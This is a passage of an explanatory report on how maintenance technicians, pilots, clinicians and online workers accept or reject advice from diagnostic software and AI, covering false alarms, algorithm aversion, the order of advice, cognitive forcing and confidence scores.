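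The same software is right in about 95% of machine-weeks, because it correctly gives no alert in 940 of them. Its vendor can honestly advertise that number, but technicians mostly notice the alerts. They get slightly more than one a week, and on average only one in six or seven correctly indicates a fault, so an accurate count can be enough to make them lose faith in the software.

Ignoring alerts can be a mistake even when most of them are false. A technician who dismissed all 59 alerts would be right in about 50 cases, but she would miss nine of the ten failures. If an inspection takes two hours and prevents a 40-hour breakdown whenever the alert is real, inspecting after every alert takes 118 hours and prevents 360 hours of breakdowns. At these rates, inspecting after every alert is worthwhile as long as a breakdown costs more than about six and a half times as much as an inspection.

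The plant could set a stricter limit. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% but also lowers detection to 70%. There are now 7 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Roughly 40% of alerts are therefore real, and technicians will find them much easier to take seriously. The plant saves about 83 hours of inspections and loses 80 hours to two extra breakdowns, so by this calculation the two settings are almost equal. If the number of alerts under the looser limit leads technicians to skip some inspections, the stricter limit is better.

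### Experience and the rejection of good advice

People sometimes reject advice that is nearly always right, and false alarms can't explain this. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to follow algorithms that outperform them. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, summarise research showing that people tend to lose trust faster after an algorithm's mistake than after a person's.

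Experts who reject a diagnosis from software may be inclined to discount advice from any source. Allen and Choudhury describe a study by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. National-security professionals heavily discounted both, which made their forecasts less accurate. If maintenance experts are similar, making the software seem more human would not persuade them.

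Allen and Choudhury's experiment took place in the IT department of a large Indian technology company. Like industrial maintenance technicians, the staff receive a fault report, find the cause and apply a fix. The company had more than 7,000 sets of repair instructions, called runbooks, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool read the text of a fault report, listed the runbooks most likely to help and carried out whichever one the worker chose. Its top recommendation was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the workers this.

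The 154 volunteers each had four hours to resolve eight reports, four by hand and four with the tool. In most cases the same four problems appeared both ways with small changes, and chance decided which method came first. Overall, people resolved about as many problems with the tool as without it. This average hid large differences by experience:

| Experience in IT | Result with the tool, compared with working by hand |
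|---|---|
| Low | Worse |
| Moderate | Significantly better |
| High | About the same |

The tool was equally accurate for all of them, so the difference came from how people used its advice. They could choose none of the listed runbooks and "release" the report, leaving the problem for someone to fix by hand later. Releases made up 79% of the errors people made in handling the advice, among both the least and the most experienced.

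Allen and Choudhury argue that the least and most experienced workers rejected good advice for different reasons. The least experienced tended to release the harder problems, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones they attempted. In interviews, they said they couldn't judge whether a recommendation was right and thought it easier to do the job by hand than to undo a mistake. The most experienced released problems that were no harder than the ones they kept. When people attempted a problem with the tool, the more experienced tended to succeed more often, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance in the strictest analysis.

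The senior staff said they refused because of what might happen. One worried that a runbook could bring down a key server, and thought that a junior colleague would never consider this. Others objected to running a script "blindly" when they could see only a short label such as "Start AWS Cluster". They believed they understood how the systems were connected and felt responsible for anything that broke.

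This caution may be good judgement on a live system, where a small chance of taking down a server can outweigh a 90% chance of closing a routine report. The experiment scored only whether people resolved the problem, so caution could lose them points but never earn any. The organisers had also made sure that the correct runbook was always on the list, so a release was never the right choice. The results therefore show how people fail to use good advice, but not whether the same senior staff would have prevented damage when every option was wrong.

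The comparison can also show only so much about experience, because the researchers could not assign experience levels and senior staff received different problems from junior staff. The difference in problems probably doesn't explain the pattern, since it also appeared within the middle grade, where everyone drew on the same pool of problems. The explanation based on ability and aversion is less certain than the pattern itself because it rests on exploratory comparisons and interviews.

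The results complicate the idea, raised by Vaccaro and colleagues, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The senior IT staff were probably better at recognising a bad recommendation, but they also had more reason to fear one, and in this experiment the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Why maintenance staff refuse system advice

Research on predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to forecast failures and schedule repairs, has repeatedly found that staff refuse the system's advice. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, looked for the reasons in research on how people accept such systems. They drew ten propositions from it and discussed each with six experts from universities and industry. Four conditions seemed to make acceptance more likely:

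- the decision-maker trusts the model and the people who built it
- the decision-maker keeps some control over the decision
- the decision-maker has enough time and attention to deal with the advice
- the organisation gives the decision to the right person

People can ignore a correct warning for reasons other than distrust. A planner with 30 open work orders may have no time to read the evidence, and a technician may agree with the warning but have no authority to stop the line. Both cases look like distrust of the model in the software's log, so a plant that responds to every refusal with a presentation on the model's accuracy may be treating the wrong problem.

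The study covers the right industry, but six expert interviews can't establish how often each reason applies or how many good suggestions staff reject. A study of a truck fleet, described later, comes closer to showing what technicians do with such advice.

Lee and Sinchaisri found other practical obstacles in an online game in which people managed a virtual kitchen. The game differs greatly from factory work, but players had to fit advice into a longer job, as technicians do. An algorithm calculated that, after the chef left, the slow server should cook two of the four burgers. Players given this tip followed it only 24–48% of the time, while players given a more intuitive but worse tip, suggested by earlier players, followed it 83–88% of the time. In the final round, 19% of those who had received the algorithm's tip found the best possible solution, compared with less than 1% of all other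 players.

Many players rejected the tip because it went against common sense. Others tried it and dropped it after a bad round, although they had often applied it poorly. One player took 41 steps on the first attempt, abandoned the tip and never got below 38. Another took 36 steps at first, kept using the tip and reached the minimum of 34 in each remaining round. A technician could make the same mistake with a pump. If the software correctly diagnoses misalignment but the technician realigns the shafts poorly, the vibration continues and the diagnosis looks wrong.

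Some players ignored the tip at first but came back to it when their own plan failed. A technician who rejects a suggested diagnosis may likewise check it later if her own proves wrong, so counting every rejection as wasted advice can overstate the loss. How much this helps depends on whether she still remembers the suggestion by then and has time to act on it.

### How following advice looks to others

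People may also reject advice because they don't want others to see them taking it. Almog tested this by hiring 450 freelancers in the United States through the job platform Upwork to sort images with help from an AI. The workers gave their own answer, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. A personnel specialist would later rate them, and the best-rated 30% would get another job at twice the pay.

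In one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. In another, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy alone. When the specialist could see how often they switched, workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first group. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

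These workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the answers were no better. They also got no better at choosing when to switch, and they accepted less of the good advice. The two falls together imply that they lost about 60 correct answers for every 100 switches they avoided.

Workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. At the end, they could choose whether the employer's public feedback on their profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had relied on the AI, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. Reassuring them that the specialist knew about their good work record did not bring their reliance back up.

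The fear was well founded. Almog later had workers rate one another, with each rater's pay depending on picking an accurate partner, and they gave lower ratings to those who used the AI. Switching to the AI's answer three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

A maintenance manager who displays each technician's acceptance rate on a dashboard may create the same pressure. The effect could be weaker in a workshop where colleagues have known each other for years, or stronger where people take pride in diagnosing a machine by ear. It could also reverse if technicians expect more blame for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly following it. Almog's experiment can't show which would happen, because the freelancers were labelling images and weren't responsible for a damaged machine. A cautious manager could review acceptance rates for whole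 teams, and discuss individual cases only after the repair has shown which diagnosis was right.

### Making people use the software

A person who rarely uses a tool has little chance to find out that it works. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues studied this problem among sales staff at an online education company, another non-industrial setting. An algorithm could match each prospective student with a teacher for a trial class. According to CUHK Business School, where Cao works, staff used it for only 20% of prospective students, mostly those unlikely to buy a course anyway.

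This habit gave the staff a biased sample of the algorithm's results. A maintenance technician would get a similar sample if she asked the software only about strange, intermittent faults. If it is right on 50% of those and 90% of ordinary faults, she will conclude that it is right only half the time and won't use it on ordinary faults, where it would help most.

The company required some staff to use the algorithm for three weeks and barred others from using it. Over the following month, when everyone could choose again, having been required to use it raised use by 15.8 percentage points. The staff also began to use it more for promising students. Cao and colleagues attribute the change to learning more than to habit. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, Sun, one of the researchers, adds that among the staff required to use it, those whose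 sales improved most during the trial tended to use it more afterwards.

However, more use does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Sun describes the algorithm's performance as comparable to the staff's own choices and possibly better, so the staff may have lost little by avoiding it. Forced use also carries more risk in a plant, where acting on a wrong diagnosis can damage a machine. It would be safer to have technicians test every suggestion for a few weeks and record the results, while leaving them free to choose the repair. They would still get the same unbiased sample of the model's work.

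### Responsibility without authority

Woods argued that users often refused diagnostic programs because the job was badly divided between them and the program. Woods would have seen this as a deeper problem than a lack of practice. In 1985, many developers instead treated refusal as a fault in the users, unrelated to how well the program worked. Some suggested winning doctors over by adding useful record-keeping features. One proposal let doctors enter facts they thought important, even though the program might not use them.

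Woods starts from what happens when someone refers a problem to a human specialist, who normally takes over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the outcome. A diagnostic program takes over the reasoning but leaves the responsibility with the user, who can only accept or reject the result and gets little help in judging it. Woods quotes a complaint about circuit-design software that left five wires for the engineer to connect. Because the engineer did not know why the program had placed the parts as it had, he had to rethink the whole layout.

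Woods called this position a double bind and expected it to make people either stop overriding altogether or reject everything. He noted that researchers had already observed the bind with simpler decision aids, but his own article analysed a hypothetical program and did not measure anyone's behaviour.

The senior IT staff provide the best support for Woods's argument. They rejected recommendations that were mostly correct because they felt responsible for the consequences. But they had more than a yes-or-no choice, since they could pick another runbook from the list or change its settings before running it. They could not see the steps the tool would carry out, which suggests that more options would not have been enough without more information. Van Oudenhoven and colleagues also support Woods by listing control over the decision as one of the conditions for acceptance, though their evidence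 is expert opinion.

There is less evidence of the predicted extremes. In the second Berlin experiment, 77 of 88 people rejected the final wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones, so it is unlikely that they were accepting or rejecting everything. The Upwork workers' behaviour changed by about four percentage points when their reliance was visible. The sales staff had no authority over the tool for three weeks, yet they chose to use it more afterwards. But none of these people risked much, and Woods's argument is about people who do. The findings are evidence against the claim that accept-or-reject systems always produce extreme behaviour, but they don't show what happens when an operator could lose his job over a shutdown.

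To test Woods's claim properly, researchers would have to give technicians the same suggestions while separately varying their responsibility for the outcome and their options besides accepting or rejecting them. None of these studies did that. A plant can still check whether its own rules make it easier to accept a diagnosis or to override it. If accepting takes one click but overriding takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, technicians have less authority than their job description says.

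European law gives some of these people a formal power to override. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and "disregard, override or reverse" the output. It mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, also to apply by 2 August 2028. Many diagnostic tools will probably fall outside the duty, because draft Commission guidance treats some predictive-maintenance tools as having no safety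 function and does not class software that warns grid operators of likely outages as high-risk. The guidance reasons partly that a false warning causes no outage, which overlooks operators who watch less closely because the software gives no warning. Even where the duty applies, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

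## Seeing the model's diagnosis before or after one's own analysis

Whoever sets up the software decides when a technician sees the model's diagnosis. It can appear with the alarm, as it did for the Berlin students, or stay hidden until she has recorded her own. Seeing it early may draw her attention away from evidence against it, but if she sees it later, she may already have made up her mind.

The table shows five possible sequences for a pump whose vibration is rising.

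| Sequence | What the technician sees and does |
|---|---|
| Model-first | She reads "probable misalignment" before looking at any data |
| Both at once | The diagnosis and the vibration plots appear on the same screen |
| Human-first with revision | She records "bearing wear", then sees "misalignment" and may change her answer |
| On request | She sees the model's diagnosis only if she asks for it |
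| Critique | She enters "bearing wear", and the software lists the evidence for and against it |

In practice these orders overlap. When everything appears at once, many people will read a one-line diagnosis before working through the plots, so this is close to the model-first order. A technician who can ask for the diagnosis may do so immediately or after an hour's work.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

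Anchoring is the pull of the first answer seen on the final judgement. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a technician thinks a bearing will last another 20 days, then sees the model's estimate of 40 days and revises hers to 26. She has moved 6 of the 20 days between her first estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

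Placing a high weight on advice can be sensible, for example when a person adopts the estimate of a much better model. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, while moving 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate.

The ratio suits estimates better than a choice among faults, because a technician can't move partway from misalignment to bearing wear. If her first diagnosis differs from the model's, she either switches to its answer or doesn't, so each case scores 0 or 1 and the average is the share of disagreements in which she switched. If she moves to a third cause, the ratio has no clear meaning. It also can't be calculated when she and the model agree from the start, because the denominator is zero, so it misses cases in which both are wrong and their agreement seems to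 confirm the diagnosis.

The weight of advice also can't be calculated when the technician sees the model's diagnosis first, because it requires an estimate made before the advice. When she makes her own diagnosis first, a low weight may mean that she is anchored on it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A statistical model of their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. On the half of the images shown with a ten-second countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

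Some of this may not be anchoring. No participants repeated the task without the AI, and a second look at an image can move an estimate towards the truth, and so towards an accurate AI. The countdown also made the unaided estimates less accurate, which would lower their weight in the calculation even if nobody relied more on the AI. The experiment gives a reasonable idea of how far experts move towards advice, but it did not compare showing the advice before and after their own analysis.

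### Thirty pilots and a poor route

An aviation experiment shows in more detail how an early suggestion affects a professional's reasoning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to re-plan flights around bad weather. Their difficulty was much like a control-room operator's, with scattered data, several plausible answers and software that could be wrong, although they were choosing routes rather than making diagnoses.

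The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

- With the sketching design, the pilot drew a route on a map from point to point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the on-request design, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With the automatic design, the pilot had all these tools, and the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

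Everyone could look at the same weather data. All the pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

| Case | Choice counted | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | The faster northern route, which the computer suggested | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
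| 4 | The shorter northern route, which the computer suggested | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In Case 1, all 30 pilots went north around a line of thunderstorms, but six of those who sketched their own route stayed farther from the storms than the computer's route did. Both choices were reasonable. To draw the route, the sketchers had to zoom in on the point where it turned towards the storms, and there they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were shown a finished route looked at it on the national map and decided that it was fine.

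The suggestion clearly helped in Case 2. The storm looked smaller to the south, but there were headwinds on that side. Four sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind map. Pilots with the computer's route avoided this mistake whether or not they had studied the winds.

In Case 3, the computer's suggestion was poor because the program treated the forecast as certain. It sent the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio between two severe storm cells that could easily have grown together. Only one of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose this one, compared with four of the ten who were shown it automatically.

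Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic design had worked out detailed routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of the sketchers and three in the on-request group. At least three of the four who took the poor route had therefore looked seriously at an alternative, so blind acceptance does not explain the result. Several pilots had planned a western route, found moderate turbulence in its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast was there. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

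Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. Some of the Berlin students opened the contrary readings without absorbing them, but these pilots noticed a problem and counted it against only one of the options. A technician diagnosing a pump could similarly reject bearing wear because one reading doesn't fit, then return to the suggested misalignment without checking whether every reading fits that.

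People who planned without a suggestion sometimes chose poor routes too. The sketcher who chose the eastern route picked one waypoint at a time and never compared the two sides of the storm as a whole. Another flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. In Case 4, pilots had to choose between saving about 2% of the fuel and keeping clear of the side a storm was moving towards. Neither choice was wrong, and the three groups did not differ reliably.

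The main result, a gap between one pilot and four, is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots. If the design had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. The sketchers never saw the computer's route, so the experiment compared early advice with no advice rather than with late advice.

A companion NASA report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith and colleagues (1997) reported on both the dispatchers and 30 pilots, apparently those from the other experiment. They concluded that an early suggestion affects how people read the situation and compare alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push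 them towards a poor decision.

### Tests of order in medicine

Medical researchers have directly compared giving advice early with giving it late. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

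In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Of the physicians, 27 saw the AI's diagnoses first, and 43 gave their own before seeing the AI's. In both groups, the software then combined the physician's and the AI's analyses and critiqued each diagnosis.

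| Measure | AI at the start | AI after the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues: radiologist reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Everett and colleagues: overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Everett and colleagues: time per case | 10.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

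The radiologists' accuracy figures cover only findings on which experts were likely to agree, since the correct answer was less certain for the rest. Seeing the AI's results early made radiologists follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This happened mostly with less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate treatment, the two groups reported 67% and 65% of what the AI flagged, so radiologists seem to have looked more carefully where an error would matter more.

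Overall accuracy was 91% with early results and 90% with late ones, but this comparison is not very informative because only 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those that differed from the AI's. In effect, the study compared radiologists who had the AI's help with radiologists who worked almost entirely without it. Those who answered first also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

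The physicians in the language-model trial made more use of advice that came after their own analysis. Those who answered first raised their average score from 75% with conventional resources to 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored three points higher still, but this difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. Those parts would matter most in a plant, but Everett and colleagues describe their trial as exploratory.

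When physicians answered first, the advice they then received was also less independent than intended, because the language model had seen their answers before it produced its analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, against 3% when it went first. Many physicians therefore got their own ideas back as a second opinion. The same can happen with a language-model assistant when a technician types, "I think it's the bearing. What do you think?", but not with a vibration classifier, which never reads the technician's notes.

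People may revise more readily when they know a case is hard. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists diagnose 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases alone, then again after reading the AI's answer. The specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. Working alone, they had been right on only 35% of cases, compared with 57% for the AI, so they had good reason to doubt their first answers.

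### Making people decide first

Requiring people to decide before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgement so that people analyse the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that a doctor must consider another hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis.

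In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 online workers with no special training. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own decision first, and the rest had to either click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

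When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people in the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its answer immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8%. People without AI found it in 49%, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The published averages imply that people in the forcing designs did about five points worse when the AI was right, which offset most of their gain when it was wrong.

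Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between having people decide before seeing the AI's answer, having them ask for it and making them wait for it. If this holds for technicians, a short delay might work about as well as requiring a formal diagnosis first, and would be much easier to introduce. Other experiments with laypeople have found little benefit from deciding first. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which it brought marginal gains, and an earlier one of their own in which the order made no detectable difference.

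Forcing also makes software less pleasant to use. The online workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse. A technician who must enter a diagnosis 20 times a shift may soon type anything just to reach the next screen.

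### The case for a human-first rule

Some people argue that professionals should always form their own judgement before seeing the machine's. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) recommends this for nuclear safety reviews, but only for findings that significantly affect safety. A general rule for plants would be justified only if early advice leads people to consider fewer causes, their independent judgement adds information, and the plant can tolerate the delay.

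There is good evidence that early advice can narrow the search. In Case 1 of the flight-planning experiment, four of the ten sketchers worked out routes on both sides of the storm, while none of the 20 other pilots did. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people withheld judgement in 35% of cases without AI advice but in only 1% with it. When they were paid for accuracy, the figures were 39% and 7%. Maintenance technicians often take another measurement because they are unsure of the diagnosis, so suppressing that doubt could lead to expensive mistakes.

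But early advice can also widen the search. In Case 3, the pilots with an automatic suggestion explored more alternatives than anyone else. The AI that Huang and colleagues tested named 270 different diseases across 82 cases, compared with 209 for a senior specialist and an average of 148 for residents. A new technician who knows four ways a pump can fail would probably search more widely if she saw a list of ten. Requiring her to make her own diagnosis first can even narrow her search, because she has to commit to one of the four. The objection to early advice is therefore strongest when the software shows a single answer.

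The claim about independent judgement depends on whether the technician and the model make the same mistakes. In the invented set of 100 faults from earlier, both were right on 58 and both wrong on 8. Even if they had chosen the same wrong cause in all eight cases, a diagnosis they agreed on would be right 58 times out of 66, or 88%, compared with 80% for the model alone. The technician's agreement therefore makes the model's diagnosis more likely to be right. If she saw that diagnosis first, she may have partly copied it, which would make her agreement weaker evidence.

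Now suppose that she is still right on 70 faults and the model on 80, but she makes every mistake the model makes. They agree on 70 right diagnoses and 20 wrong ones, so a shared diagnosis is right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the model alone. Her agreement provides no reassurance, even though she reached her answer without help.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, call it "false confirmation" when an AI's error reinforces a person's matching error. They found signs of it among 28 pathology experts, who relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own incorrect estimate. Time pressure weakened the effect. The design and number of participants match those in *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment.

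Agreement discourages people from reconsidering their diagnosis. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 laypeople chose a diagnosis for a described illness and then heard a recommendation that the researchers had written to agree or disagree with it. They changed their answer in 45.7% of cases after disagreement and 1.2% after agreement, and agreement also made them more confident. The researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong, so these reactions may often have been sensible.

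Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which false confirmation, where the AI agrees with a physician's wrong diagnosis, accounted for two-thirds of physicians' errors when they worked with an AI. A high share can partly reflect success at resolving disagreements, since a team that settled every disagreement correctly would have only shared errors left. Showing the model's diagnosis first doesn't solve the problem either, because a technician who would have made the same mistake on her own is unlikely to reject it when the software suggests it. The best protection is probably a test that could prove the shared diagnosis wrong, such as measuring the shaft alignment before ordering a bearing.

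A more serious objection to answering first is that people who have committed to an answer may ignore good advice. The radiologists who answered first did four points better when the AI was wrong and two points worse when it was right. On these figures, answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. For the online workers, the same calculation gives a threshold of about one in five. Both thresholds are rough because the differences behind them are small or indirect, but an error rate of one in ten is well below either.

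As with overrides, the cost of each error matters. With a model that is wrong one time in ten, the radiologists' figures would still favour answering first if errors made on wrong advice cost more than four and a half times as much as errors made on right advice. An unnecessary turbine strip-down could easily cost that much more, but an unnecessary filter change would not.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the model's added little time in the medical studies. Radiologists took just over three minutes per image on average in either order. Physicians who answered first needed about one extra minute per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. But both groups had all the information they needed on a screen, whereas a technician may need to spend an hour taking gauge readings before she has a diagnosis worth recording.

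The extra analysis is worthwhile only if wrong repairs are serious enough. If it takes five minutes per fault, it adds 500 minutes of work per 100 faults. If a human-first rule prevents two more wrong repairs than it causes over those 100 faults, it saves time only when the average wrong repair wastes more than 250 minutes, or just over four hours.

In an emergency, waiting for an independent diagnosis can do more harm than anchoring. An operator whose cooling flow is falling may have only a few minutes to act. Time pressure seems to increase anchoring on the AI's answer, but it may also make that answer more useful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI support cut the average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points under a countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 without one, although the difference between these reductions could be due to chance. However, when wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements,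 the resulting errors averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

### Which order for which job

None of these studies compared the two orders among maintenance technicians or plant operators, so any advice for plants has to be inferred from studies of pilots, doctors and laypeople.

Operators with only minutes to act should probably see the model's diagnosis immediately, next to the readings most likely to contradict it. They can often make the plant safe before they know the cause, for example by starting the standby pump if that is the right response to all the likely faults. Once the process is stable, an engineer who hasn't seen the model's answer can analyze the data.

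Showing the model's diagnosis first also suits routine faults that a technician can check quickly, provided the model is usually right. If the software suggests misalignment and she can measure it in ten minutes, the measurement will expose most wrong suggestions, so writing down her own theory beforehand adds little.

Having the technician diagnose first makes most sense before an expensive or dangerous decision, such as opening a turbine or clearing a damaged machine to run. She could record her most likely cause and one alternative before the software shows its diagnosis. This would also give the plant a label that the software hasn't influenced, if it later retrains the model. If the software uses a language model, the model should produce its diagnosis before it receives hers.

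For an unfamiliar machine with many possible faults, it may be better for the model to show several possible causes than one. Layton and colleagues suggested a similar design for pilots, in which the computer would offer the best route on each side of a storm so that pilots had to compare the two. The researchers warned that people could still fixate on the list and miss a better answer outside it. A technician could reduce that risk by spending a minute or two noting her own ideas before seeing the list.

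A critique is most useful once a technician has settled on a diagnosis and is about to order parts, because it can point out evidence she has overlooked. Showing the model's answer only on request suits an experienced technician using an unproven model, because it lets her work in her own way. However, a technician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for the model's answer.

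## Confidence scores, evidence and explanations shown with a diagnosis

Vendors usually add a confidence percentage, a few plots or a list of reasons to a diagnosis, partly in the hope that people will notice when the diagnosis is wrong. The table shows four possible additions to a diagnosis of gear wear in a noisy gearbox.

| Addition | Example | How it could expose a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
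| Confidence score | 78% | The technician sees that this diagnosis deserves a check |
| Raw evidence | The vibration spectrum and the latest oil analysis | She may notice signs of another fault |
| Account of the model's reasoning | Vibration at the tooth-meshing frequency counted most, then oil temperature | She may know that the temperature sensor is faulty |
| Warning about known errors | The model often mistakes a loose mounting for gear wear | She can check the mounting first |

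Researchers use the words "explanation" and "transparency" for several of these, so studies that seem to conflict have often tested different things.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help a technician choose which diagnoses to check. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 gearbox faults. Its confidence is 98% for 60 of the diagnoses and 78% for the other 40, and both scores match how often it is right. About nine of its ten errors are among those 40. Suppose also that a check takes an hour and catches 80% of errors, and that a wrong repair wastes ten hours. Checking all 100 diagnoses takes 100 hours and prevents 80 hours of wasted work, while checking only the 40 takes 40 hours and prevents about 70.

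Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave online workers a model's answers and confidence scores for three tasks unrelated to industry. In one, people judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The model alone was right on 84%, people alone on 82%, and people with the model's answer and score on 89%. Seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 reviews it was least confident about. No group saw the answers without the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores contributed.

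The raw scores were also poorly calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them before the experiment. A plant would have to correct its own scores using its repair records, and do so again when it installs new machines. Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show the technician what to check, and it gives her no reason to suspect an error that the model makes with high confidence.

### The cost of checking

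People may follow wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. By this reasoning, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the advice clearly easier than solving the case alone.

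A heat map on a picture of a circuit board can pass this test. It colours the area the model flags as a possible defect, such as a missing capacitor. An inspector can then check within a second or two whether the capacitor is there, whereas without the map she would have to search the whole board.

A list of feature weights usually doesn't help a technician check a gearbox diagnosis. The list might give vibration at the tooth-meshing frequency a weight of 0.42 and oil temperature a weight of 0.21. Those numbers describe what influenced the model, but to find out whether the teeth are worn, the technician still needs the same oil sample or internal inspection she would have needed without the list.

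Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with online workers who had to find the true exit from a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some workers saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

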